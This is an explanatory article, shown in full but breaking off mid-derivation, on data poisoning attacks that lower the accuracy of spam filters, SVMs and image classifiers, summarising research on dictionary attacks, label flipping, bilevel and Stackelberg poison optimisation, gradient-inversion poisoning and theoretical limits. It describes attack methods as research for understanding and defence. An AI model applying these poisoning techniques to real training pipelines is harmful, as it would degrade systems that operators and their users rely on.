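# Data poisoning that lowers test accuracy, and why a trusted validation set exposes it

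## What data poisoning is and what it means to lower accuracy

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Such a model learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. A spam filter, for example, can be trained on messages marked "spam" or "legitimate" until it has learned which features go with each label and can label new messages. Anyone who can add examples to the training data therefore has some influence over the filter. The earliest known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

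Spam filters are a convenient example because much of their training data comes from strangers. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe an organisation that runs the open-source filter SpamBayes on all its users' incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for instance weekly, to keep up with changes in what people send. Any incoming message, including one from an attacker, may become training data. The labels are often no more carefully controlled. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that they frequently come from users' own actions. A user who drags a message into the junk folder, for example, effectively labels it as spam.

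### Training data, test data and accuracy

The labelled examples that the algorithm fits are the training data. Developers normally keep some labelled examples out of training. They use some of these, the validation data, during development, for example to choose between two versions of the filter or to decide how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it. They save the rest, the test data, for the end, to estimate how well the finished filter will do on future mail. People also use these terms more loosely, and in the security literature a "validation set" is often any separate data used to check a finished model.

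Accuracy is the share of examples that the model labels correctly. A filter that labels 960 of 1,000 test messages correctly has a test accuracy of 96% and an error rate of 4%. These figures estimate the model's true accuracy and error rate, which nobody can observe directly. Suya and colleagues write the true error rate as a risk, the probability that the model's label *h*(*x*) differs from the true label *y* when a message and its label come from the clean, unpoisoned distribution. True accuracy is one minus this risk.

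Accuracy depends on the mix of messages. In the email collection that Nelson and colleagues used, 52,790 of 92,189 messages were spam, so a filter that marked every message as spam would be 57% accurate but useless. Accuracy also gives equal weight to false positives (legitimate messages in the spam folder) and false negatives (spam in the inbox), which are quite different mistakes. SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", which complicates the count. Since users find a pile of unsure messages nearly as troublesome as lost mail, Nelson and colleagues reported how much legitimate mail was labeled either spam or unsure.

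A model's accuracy on its own training data is a poor measure of its accuracy on new data. A filter that stored every training message with its label and looked up the answer would score 100% on the training data but have no basis for classifying a new message. Practical algorithms are less extreme, but they can still overfit, which means fitting peculiarities of the training set that do not recur elsewhere. Developers therefore judge a model on separate data. Poisoning is another reason to do this, because a model that reproduces an attacker's false labels is scored as correct on those examples. The training score can stay high while the filter gets worse at classifying new messages.

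### Poisoning and attacks on a finished model

Spammers were attacking filters long before anyone poisoned one, usually by misspelling words that look like spam or padding the text with harmless ones so that the existing filter would let the message through. Researchers call this evasion. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish it from poisoning, which happens while the model is being trained, whereas evasion happens after the model is deployed. Poisoning changes the filter itself and so affects messages the attacker never sent or saw, while evasion changes only the attacker's message and leaves the filter's accuracy on everyone else's mail the same.

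Data poisoning does not include model poisoning or accidental errors. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's parameters directly, which can happen when many participants train a model together and each sends in updates. Accidental errors are unintended, as when users mislabel messages by clicking the wrong button. Thousands of such clicks may harm a filter, and the damage can look much like the damage from an attack.

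### Availability and integrity

Computer security has long distinguished between attacks that stop a system from serving its users and attacks that make it do what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues apply this distinction to machine learning. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system's services, while an integrity violation forces the system to produce outputs that match the attacker's objective. They classify poisoning attacks by how widely they damage the model's performance. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all inputs, while targeted and backdoor poisoning cause errors on a small set and count as integrity violations. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, a 2018 study of poisoned regression models, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues add that an integrity attack preserves the model's predictions on inputs outside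 its target.

NIST's availability category includes attacks that lower accuracy, but also attacks that make a model slower or use more electricity while its answers stay correct. Measuring accuracy will not reveal the latter. In the poisoning literature, "availability attack" nearly always means an attack that lowers accuracy. Many authors also call this indiscriminate poisoning, but *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses "availability attack" only for altering the entire training set and "indiscriminate" for adding new examples or making unrestricted changes to existing ones.

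Older papers need careful reading because the terms have changed meaning. Nelson and colleagues classified violations by the direction of the error. Spam that got through was an integrity violation, and legitimate mail that was filtered out was an availability violation. They classified attacks separately as targeted or indiscriminate. By 2011, Huang, Joseph and colleagues were describing availability attacks, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, as causing so many errors of both kinds that the system became effectively unusable. Some spam filter failures therefore fall into different classes depending on which definitions one uses.

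A spam filter that blocks all mail makes no mistakes on spam, and its only errors are blocked legitimate messages. But nobody can use it, so it is an availability case under both the old and new definitions. Its accuracy equals the share of spam in the mail. If half the messages are spam, a filter that used to score 96% falls to 50%. If 90% are spam, it falls only to 90%, even though users lose all their legitimate mail in both cases.

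An attack that makes a filter block one firm's mail is harder to classify. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) opens with a competitor who floods a customer with spam containing the firm's name until the filter treats the name as a sign of spam. Nelson and colleagues classed such an attack as targeted availability because legitimate mail was lost. The 2025 taxonomy classes it as targeted poisoning, and so as an integrity violation. The newer label fits the customer's experience better than the firm's. If the firm sends 5 of every 1,000 messages the customer receives, the filter's accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, even though the service has broken down completely for the firm.

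Poisoning that causes failure on all mail in one language is a subpopulation attack, a type that Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The errors fall on ordinary messages that belong to a group. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places these attacks between availability and targeted poisoning, while Vassilev and colleagues classify them as targeted poisoning, which makes this an integrity attack. Calling the attack targeted is reasonable if the language accounts for 2% of the mail but harder to justify if it accounts for half. Huang and colleagues had already described specificity as a continuous spectrum, which seems more accurate than a sharp boundary.

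A filter that fails only when a message contains a particular trigger word has a backdoor, which is generally considered an integrity attack. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) uses a keyword in an email as its example. The attacker must first plant the association in the training data, then put the word into a later message. The filter handles mail without the trigger as before.

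### What an attacker controls and knows

How much harm an attacker can do depends first on which parts of the training data they can control. An attacker may control only the labels, for instance by using a group of accounts to report legitimate newsletters as spam. Giving examples wrong labels while leaving their content unchanged is called label flipping. In other common cases, the attacker supplies the content but someone else assigns the label. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then labels it. Poisoning under this restriction, with labels that look correct for their examples, is called a clean-label attack.

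In their study of a spam filter, Nelson and colleagues gave the attacker partial control of the training data. They assumed that an attacker could write any message body but not the headers, and that the organisation would always train on the attack messages as spam. They chose this restriction themselves. An attacker who could get messages into the training set as legitimate mail might do more, including helping spam reach the inbox.

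Adding examples is generally easier than altering existing ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang explain why in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). Systems constantly collect new product reviews, insurance claims and user feedback, whereas an attacker has to break into the system to change a stored record. Even an attacker who can add any number of examples can add only what the system accepts. For example, pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, and a defender may discard examples that lie too far from the rest.

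Attackers differ in what they know about a system as well as in what they control. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, divide this knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the model (including its training algorithm and settings) and the test data. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Someone who wants to poison a spam filter may know only which language its users write in. A better-informed attacker might collect similar mail, train a substitute filter on it, design the poison against the substitute and hope that it also works on the real filter. Jagielski and colleagues, in their regression study, call this a black-box attack, but their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the features it uses,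 which makes the attack grey-box by NIST's definitions.

Researchers often assume that the attacker has full knowledge. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this by arguing that security should not depend on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often work out the details. A defence that works against the best-informed attacker should also work against one who knows less. The assumption is most questionable when it includes the test data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes attackers who have only the training data from those who also have the test data, and notes that the second kind is not always realistic because test data is often proprietary. The distinction matters a good deal to a defender who plans to rely on a test set.

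### The poison budget

The poison budget is the amount of training data the attacker controls. Researchers measure it in two ways, so a percentage is ambiguous unless the method is given. Steinhardt and colleagues and Suya and colleagues both use the ratio of poisoned to clean data. With *n* clean examples and a budget of ε, the attacker may add up to ε*n* poisoned ones. Nelson and colleagues use the poisoned share of the final mixture, which is why they needed 101 attack emails, rather than 100, to reach 1% of a training set that began with 10,000 clean messages. Jagielski and colleagues define both quantities. If α is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, the poisoned share of the mixture is α/(1 + α). For example, adding three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones gives a poisoned share of 3/103, or 2.9%.

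| Poisoned examples added per 100 clean ones | Ratio to clean data | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 30% | 23.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% |

At small budgets, it hardly matters whether poison is measured as a ratio to the clean examples or as a share of the whole mixture. At larger ones, the choice can make the same attack look stronger or weaker, particularly since Suya and colleagues call an attack effective only when the added error exceeds the poisoning ratio. With 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, an attack would have to raise error by more than 30 percentage points to count as effective, but by only a little over 23 if the threshold were the share. Label flipping needs a different calculation because it turns clean examples into poisoned ones. Changing 3 labels in a set of 100 leaves 97 clean examples, which gives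 a share of 3% and a ratio of 3.1%.

Neither count reflects the size of the examples. In one experiment by Nelson and colleagues, the attack emails were 2% of the messages but contained more than six times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail combined. A defender who counted only messages would have greatly underestimated how much text the attacker had added.

Researchers judge an availability attack by its effect on clean data, whatever the attacker's budget. In the set-up that Suya and colleagues use, the attacker adds poison to a clean training set, the victim trains on the mixture, and the researchers measure the model's errors on fresh examples from the clean distribution. A defender with similar examples that the attacker has not touched could make the same measurement. This is why availability attacks are claimed to be comparatively easy to expose, since they succeed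 only to the extent that they lower the model's accuracy.

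## Attacks that mislabel or add a small share of the training data

The simplest way to make a model less accurate is to mislabel some of its training examples. For example, a spam filter might use only one feature of a message, the percentage of its letters that are capitals. It is trained on five legitimate messages with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4% capitals, and five spam messages with 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10%. Training averages each class, which gives 2% for legitimate mail and 8% for spam. The filter then gives each new message the label of the nearer average, so its decision boundary, where the label changes, is midway between the averages, at 5%.

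Suppose an attacker relabels the spam message with 10% capitals as legitimate. The legitimate average rises to 3.3%, the spam average falls to 7.5%, and the boundary moves to 5.4%, so a new spam message with 5.2% capitals gets through. But if the attacker also relabels the legitimate message with 0% capitals as spam, the averages become 4% and 6%, and the boundary goes back to 5%. Random label flipping, in which the attacker picks the examples by chance, is weak partly because flips that fall evenly on both classes tend to cancel. An attacker who flips labels in only one direction can do more damage with the same number of flips.

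Adding a message can do far more damage than relabelling one, because the attacker also chooses its content. A single extra message with 56% capitals and the label "legitimate" raises the legitimate average to 11%, which is above the spam average. The boundary moves to 9.5%, and the filter treats everything below it as spam. It gets six of the ten original messages wrong, including all the legitimate ones. Few real learning algorithms are as sensitive to one extreme value as an average is, and a defender could easily spot such an odd message. But more sophisticated attacks also depend on finding the examples that move the boundary furthest.

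A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step uses a gradient, which describes how changing each parameter would change the loss, a numerical measure of the model's errors on some examples. An image and a mislabelled copy of it change the parameters in opposite directions. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this a feature collision in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). They trained a simple model to tell dresses from coats on 10,800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. Each poisoned image showed a dress with a coat faintly or strongly overlaid, and was labelled "dress". The poisoned images produced larger gradients than the clean ones. The imbalance was even greater when they added the poison to a network they had already trained, because the clean images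 by then produced only small gradients.

Even so, wrong labels alone have little effect on a neural network's accuracy when it has plenty of clean data. Lu, Kamath and Yu tested this in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They added images whose labels had been changed by a fixed rule, such as relabelling a 3 as a 7. At a poison budget of 3%, accuracy fell by 1.52 percentage points for logistic regression, a simple linear model, but by only 0.05 and 0.01 points for two neural networks. When there were as many mislabelled images as clean ones, the networks still lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points.

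### Turning ordinary words into signs of spam

The 2008 attack by Nelson and colleagues on SpamBayes needs no wrong labels. The attacker sends spam filled with ordinary words, and the organisation trains its filter on these messages as spam. The filter then associates the words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail that contains them. Careful labelling by hand does not stop the attack, because the attack messages really are spam. The attacker may want users to read other spam. If the filter hides enough legitimate mail, users will search their spam folders or turn the filter off, and either way they will see more advertisements.

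SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Before smoothing, the score is *s*/(*s* + *h*), where *s* is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate ones. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a technical term appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Its score is 0.05, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain the term, it appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. If the same messages also contain a common word that was in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, that word's score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack therefore works mainly through less common words, such as names and jargon, which often mark a message as legitimate.

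SpamBayes gives each message a score between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 of the message's most informative words, ignoring words with scores near 0.5. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate at 0.15 or below, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues derived the best attack from two properties of this procedure. Adding a word to an attack message does not change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word in the attack messages.

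No message can contain every possible word, so the researchers tried two approximations. One used all 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. The other used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The lists shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also had slang and common misspellings, and it did more damage. The researchers also simulated the ideal attack, which includes every possible word, and the filter soon marked all legitimate mail as spam.

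The main experiment began with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 messages from the Usenet version of the attack, 1% of the enlarged training set, caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack hardly changed how the filter handled spam. Since half the test mail was legitimate, accuracy fell by at most about 18 percentage points.

Nelson and colleagues did not account for someone inspecting the training data, where messages as long as a dictionary would stand out. Some filters would also be less vulnerable, such as SpamAssassin, which uses a similar learning method as only one part of a broader system. Still, the attack showed that a stranger could make a filter useless by sending emails, without access to the filter, its training data or its labels.

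An attacker who knows more can use shorter messages. In a focused version of the attack, the attacker tries to block particular legitimate emails by guessing some of their words. When the attacker used 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its label for 60% of the 20 target emails. This integrity attack uses the same mechanism.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

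The dictionary attack depends on a convenient feature of SpamBayes, that more words are always better. For most models, the attacker has no such rule and must search for harmful examples. Researchers usually write the search as two nested optimisation problems:

maximise over *P*: *L*(*V*, *w*(*P*))

where *w*(*P*) is the *w* that minimises *L*(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*)

Here *T* is the clean training data, with *n* examples, and *P* is the poison, with at most ε*n* examples for a budget of ε. *T* ∪ *P* is the mixture. *w* stands for the model's parameters, and *L*(*D*, *w*) is the loss of a model with parameters *w* on a dataset *D*. *V* is a set of clean examples that the attacker uses to estimate the damage. The first line describes the attacker, who wants the trained model to do as badly as possible on clean data. The second describes the defender, who trains on the mixture without knowing that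 part of it is poison. Attackers optimise loss instead of accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps. A slight change to one poisoned image usually leaves every prediction the same, so the attacker can't tell from accuracy how to change the image to do more damage.

The problem is hard because the poison affects the loss on *V* only through the trained parameters. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in *P* is the product of how much *w*(*P*) changes with the poison and how much the loss on *V* changes with *w*. The second factor is routine to calculate, but the first requires the attacker to predict the result of retraining. Retraining the model for every small change to every poisoned example would give the first factor, but would take an enormous amount of computation. Holding the model fixed takes little computation but gives zero, since the poison has no effect on a model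 that never trains on it.

In the capital-letters filter, predicting the effect of an added message takes one line of algebra. A message labeled "legitimate" with *x*% capitals makes the legitimate average (10 + *x*)/6, so each extra point of *x* moves the boundary by one twelfth of a point. More capitals therefore help the attacker, up to whatever limit the defender enforces. For realistic models, the difficulty of making this prediction largely determines which attacks are possible.

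One shortcut is to assume that the attacker wants to maximise the same loss that the defender minimises, which is the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. This removes the nesting, and Steinhardt and colleagues used it against simple linear models. But that loss can be high just because the model fits the poison badly, which does not itself lower test accuracy. When Lu and colleagues tried this shortcut on a neural network for MNIST, the network's accuracy on clean images rose from 99.13% to 99.55%.

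### Solving it for support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found an exact way to predict the result of retraining a support vector machine (SVM), a widely used type of model. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible, while allowing some errors but penalizing them. Only the training examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side affect the boundary. The others could move a little without changing it. The training problem is also convex, meaning that its loss is shaped like a single bowl, so training reaches the same result wherever it starts.

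Because of these properties, the best boundary shifts smoothly when a poisoned example moves by a tiny amount, as long as no training example changes its role (on the edge, over the edge or irrelevant). A set of linear equations gives the shift. The attacker copies an example from one class and gives the copy the other class's label. They then calculate which direction would most increase the loss on *V*, move the copy a small step that way, update the SVM and repeat until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the equations fail once an example changes its role.

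Biggio and colleagues first ran the procedure on artificial points in a plane, with 25 training points per class. With a straight boundary, damage kept increasing as the poisoned point moved outwards, so the attack ended in a corner of the area they allowed, much like the message with 56% capitals. They then tested pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0). Each SVM had 100 training images, and the attacker had another 500 to measure the damage. In the runs they present, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Because the starting image was already mislabelled, the experiment also compared a random label flip with an optimised example, and the optimised example did far more harm. Optimisation also made the mislabelled digits look more like their labels. For instance, the foot of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

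The training sets were tiny, which helps explain how one image could raise the error by more than ten percentage points. With only 100 images of 784 pixels each, an SVM can place its boundary in many different ways, and one more image can move it a long way. Results also varied a lot between random samples. Lu and colleagues later repeated the attack on 1s and 7s with larger training sets, keeping the poison at 3% of the clean data, and found that it became less effective as the sets grew.

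The attacker in the 2012 experiments also had the advantage of knowing the training data and the learning algorithm and choosing the label of the added image. Biggio and colleagues defended the first of these assumptions, knowledge of the training data, as a worst case and noted that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. They were more concerned about letting the attacker choose the label, since in many systems people assign the labels and an attacker would have to fool them too.

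### From one poisoned image to thousands

The assumptions behind the SVM method don't hold for deep networks, which often have millions of parameters. Their training problem is not convex, so the same data can lead to different final parameters, and no short set of equations describes the result. The standard formula for a model's response requires inverting a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. For a network with a million parameters, that table has a trillion entries. Earlier attacks also built poisoned examples one at a time, which is practical for a handful but not for 3% of a large dataset.

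In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues published an attack that avoided the exact formula by tracing the poison's effect back through a number of training steps. It worked on small subsets of MNIST. On the full dataset, Lu and colleagues found that preparing the poison for a small convolutional network (a type commonly used for images) took 2,153 hours, about three months, and lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points.

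Their own method treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the defender follows by training on the mixture. This is the same two-level problem as before, but it emphasizes the order of moves, because a good leader anticipates the follower's response. When they reversed the order and let the defender lead, the drop in test accuracy for the convolutional network on MNIST shrank from 1.11 to 0.47 points.

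The attacker alternates between improving the poison and training a simulated victim on it. To decide how to change the poison, they use the total gradient, which includes the victim's expected response:

−(∂²*f*/∂*P*∂*w*) · (∂²*f*/∂*w*²)⁻¹ · (∂*g*/∂*w*)

In this formula, *f* is the defender's loss on the mixture, *L*(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*), and *g* is the loss on the attacker's clean data, *L*(*V*, *w*). The first factor measures how a change in the poison changes the gradient of the training loss. The second converts that into a change in the parameters, which is smaller where the training loss curves more steeply. The third measures how the change in the parameters affects the loss on clean data. The second factor contains the enormous table, but the attacker needs only its product with the third, which a standard numerical method can compute without writing the table out.

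One of their tests shows how much the prediction matters. When they skipped training the simulated victim, the poison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.05 points and that of a simple neural network by 0.02. With 20 training steps for each change to the poison, the drops were 2.79 and 1.50 points.

The attacker trains a second network, a generator, to produce many poisoned images together. The generator takes a clean image with its label and returns an altered image. The label stays the same, which makes this a clean-label attack. Adjusting the generator changes all of its outputs at once, so the running time does not grow with the number of poisoned images. The attacker first trains the generator to reproduce clean images. Without this step, the poisoned images looked unnatural and did less than half as much damage.

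The table gives the results at a poison budget of 3%. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18 is an 18-layer network that was commonly used for such images.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy drop, label flipping | Accuracy drop, Stackelberg attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 points | 2.79 points |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 points | 1.50 points |
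| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 points | 1.11 points |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 points | 4.29 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 points | 5.54 points |

These drops are modest next to those in the spam filter and SVM experiments, although ResNet-18's error rate more than doubled as its accuracy fell to 89.41%. Larger budgets increased the damage only slowly. Still, the attack harmed neural networks more than the same budget of flipped labels, which had almost no effect on them. Preparing the poison for ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

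The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the type of model and the training procedure, but not the test data. To test an attacker with less knowledge, the researchers prepared poison against one type of model and used it on another. Poison made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison made for the convolutional network reduced logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than poison made for logistic regression did. An attacker who does not know the victim's model may therefore do best to prepare the poison against a more complex one, at least on a dataset as simple as MNIST.

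### New poison at every training step

Neither these attacks nor earlier ones came close to making a neural network useless by poisoning a small share of its data. Attackers had done that much damage in a different setting, where several computers train a model together and each sends in a gradient. A malicious participant can wreck the model because it can send any numbers as its gradient. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, asked whether someone who can send only training examples could do the same damage.

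At each training step, their attacker first works out a harmful gradient and then searches for images that would produce something close to it. Researchers developed this kind of search, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct people's private data from the gradients they share. A matching image always exists in a privacy attack because a real image produced the gradient, but the poisoning attacker's gradient may not have a match. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the convolutional network in the experiments had 1.6 million parameters, so most possible gradients do not correspond to any image.

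Poisoned images sometimes broke training even when their gradients only approximately matched the harmful gradient the attacker wanted. The most effective harmful gradient was the average clean gradient, shifted by a chosen multiple of the normal variation in each parameter's gradient. With poison making up 1% of every batch (the group of examples used in one training step), three of four training runs broke down, and accuracy fell to chance level, about 10% with ten classes. The poisoned images had valid pixel values but did not have to look like photographs. The attack became weaker when Bouaziz and colleagues required them to stay close to real images.

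The training method also made a large difference. The breakdowns at 1% occurred with plain stochastic gradient descent, which applies the average gradient directly. With Adam, a common alternative that rescales gradients first, the convolutional network did not collapse. Its best validation accuracy was 67.1% without poison, 66.3% with 1% poison and 62.1% with 20%, although at 20% it took 22 passes through the data to reach its best result instead of four. A small vision transformer, a newer type of image model, did collapse under Adam, but only at higher levels of poison. Early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that scored best on validation data during training, also limited the damage, but a defender can use it only if their validation data are good enough to show when the model was at its best.

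The attacker needs powers that most data poisoners lack, since most have to prepare their examples once, before training starts, and never see the model's parameters. This attacker can read the current parameters at every step and add newly made poison to every batch, though without seeing the batch's clean examples. The attacker also knows how the training program combines gradients and updates the model, and has separate data from the same source as the training data. In the 2025 version of the paper, Bouaziz and colleagues call this a worst-case attacker and say it is impractical for now. They leave open whether the attack would work with estimated parameters or with fewer chances to add poison, so their result does not show that someone who posts poisoned images online could lower a network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

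## How much accuracy a small share of poison can cost

A defender who tests a model will almost certainly notice a 30-percentage-point drop in accuracy, but may attribute a one-point drop to chance. The attacks described so far have caused drops of both sizes with poisoning budgets of 3% or less. The difference depends partly on the attacker's skill, but at least as much on the data and the learning algorithm.

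### The worst case for any learning algorithm

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a paper by Kearns and Li first presented in 1988, considers a learning algorithm that requests examples one at a time. Most of the examples are honest, but with a fixed probability an adversary supplies one instead, with any content and any label. The adversary knows the correct rule and the algorithm's current state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that, under very weak conditions, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below *e* unless the malicious share of the examples is less than *e*/(1 + *e*). Guaranteeing 90% accuracy, for example, requires that less than about 9% of the examples be malicious. Equivalently, if the number of poisoned examples is 3% of the number of clean ones, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 3%.

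A short proof in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows why the limit exists. Suppose 3 of every 100 clean messages are invoices, and a filter has to choose between two rules that differ only in whether they treat invoices as legitimate or as spam. The attacker adds three invoices with the wrong label for every 100 clean messages. The training data then contain equal numbers of invoices marked "spam" and "legitimate", whichever rule is correct. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Any algorithm that classifies invoices correctly in one case misclassifies them in the other, where its error rate on clean mail is therefore 3%.

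Random mistakes are much less harmful. If each label is wrong with probability *r*, a rule whose true error rate is *e* disagrees with a share *r* + *e*(1 − 2*r*) of the labels. When 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of all labels, and a rule with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 14%. The more accurate rule still fits the data better, so an algorithm with enough examples can find it, even when almost half the labels are wrong. The attacker in the invoice example does more damage with fewer wrong labels by putting them all on one kind of message.

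Kearns and Li's bound is the minimum error for the worst possible data. If real data contains no group of messages as ambiguous as the invoices, 3% poison might do less harm. The malicious share is still essentially a lower limit on the error when the adversary can remove honest examples as well as add false ones, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

Kearns and Li showed that an algorithm can limit the damage, keeping its error below *e* if the malicious share is less than a quarter of *e*. It does this by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. With 3% poison, this would hold the error to about 12%. But the result assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect on clean data, and searching for the best rule can take impractically long. The general method for making a fast algorithm resistant tolerates far less poison,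 and the tolerable share shrinks as the task requires more examples, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains. Practical algorithms usually minimise a loss instead of counting disagreements, and with many losses, one extreme example can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

### Why some datasets lose 3 points and others 30

Suya and colleagues ran four of the strongest known attacks, at a poisoning budget of 3%, against undefended linear SVMs, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The four attacks did similar damage on most datasets, but the damage varied enormously between datasets. The table gives the most damaging attack on each dataset. Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains emails for training spam filters.

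| Dataset | Clean error | Added error | Class gap ÷ spread | Class gap ÷ room for poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
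| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

(The paper's text gives about 9 points for Dogfish.) Results for logistic regression were similar. Clean accuracy did not predict vulnerability well. Adult had by far the highest clean error but lost only 3.2 points. The researchers made the filtered version of Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary. This made the clean task almost perfectly solvable but left the attack as strong as before.

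The last two columns contain the explanation that Suya and colleagues propose, which they worked out exactly for a model with a single feature. If legitimate messages are centred on −1 and spam on +1, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best boundary is at 0 and misclassifies 16% of messages. The attacker may place poison anywhere between −*u* and *u*. The most harmful poison sits at the ends, labelled "spam" at −*u* and "legitimate" at *u*.

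SVMs commonly use the hinge loss. An example has no loss if it is at least one unit inside the correct side of the boundary, and the loss rises by one for every unit it falls short. In this simplified model, training can only move the boundary or swap the labels on its two sides. With the correct labels, the clean messages have an average loss of 0.40 and each poisoned message has a loss of about 1 + *u*. With the labels swapped, the clean messages have an average loss of 2.01 and the poisoned messages have none. At a budget of 3%, swapping gives the lower total loss once 0.03 × (1 + *u*) exceeds 1.61, at a *u* of about 53. The error rate then jumps from 16% to 84%. If the attacker has to keep *u* below that threshold, the poison only moves the boundary slightly and adds less than 0.1 points of error.

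Moving the classes apart, to −3 and +3, makes the attack harder. Swapping the labels now raises the average loss on clean messages by 3.99, so the attacker has to place poison about 132 units from the centre. If the poison is any closer, the attack adds less than 0.2 points. More spread within each class makes the attack easier, because the classes overlap more and swapping the labels raises the loss less. The attacker therefore benefits when the classes are close together, when each class is widely spread, or when there is plenty of room for extreme examples.

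The damage is less abrupt in real models because they have many features and their boundaries can turn partway instead of reversing. Suya and colleagues measured the same quantities along the direction in which the clean model separates the classes. The gap between the classes is about 1% of the room available to the attacker on Enron and 24% on the digits 6 and 9, partly because pixel values cannot leave a fixed range. As the researchers acknowledge, these are correlations across a handful of datasets, although changing one factor at a time on the digits 1 and 7 also changed the vulnerability gradually.

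### The poison needed to reach a given bad model

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, approached the question from the other end. They started with a particular bad model and calculated how much poison an attacker would need to make training produce it. Training settles where the average gradient of the loss is zero. At a bad model, the clean data have a non-zero gradient, which would normally move the parameters away. The poison has to cancel it:

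*g*(*T*) + ε*g*(*P*) = 0

Here *g*(*T*) and *g*(*P*) are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at the bad model, and ε is the poison budget. With a budget of 3%, the average gradient of the poisoned examples must be about 33 times as large as that of the clean ones and point in the opposite direction. Whether such examples exist depends on the loss.

For logistic regression with two classes, let *t* be the model's score for an example, with its sign chosen so that *t* is positive when the model agrees with the label. A larger *t* means that the model is more confident. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>). Taking the inner product of each example's gradient with the model's parameters *w* reduces the gradient to one number:

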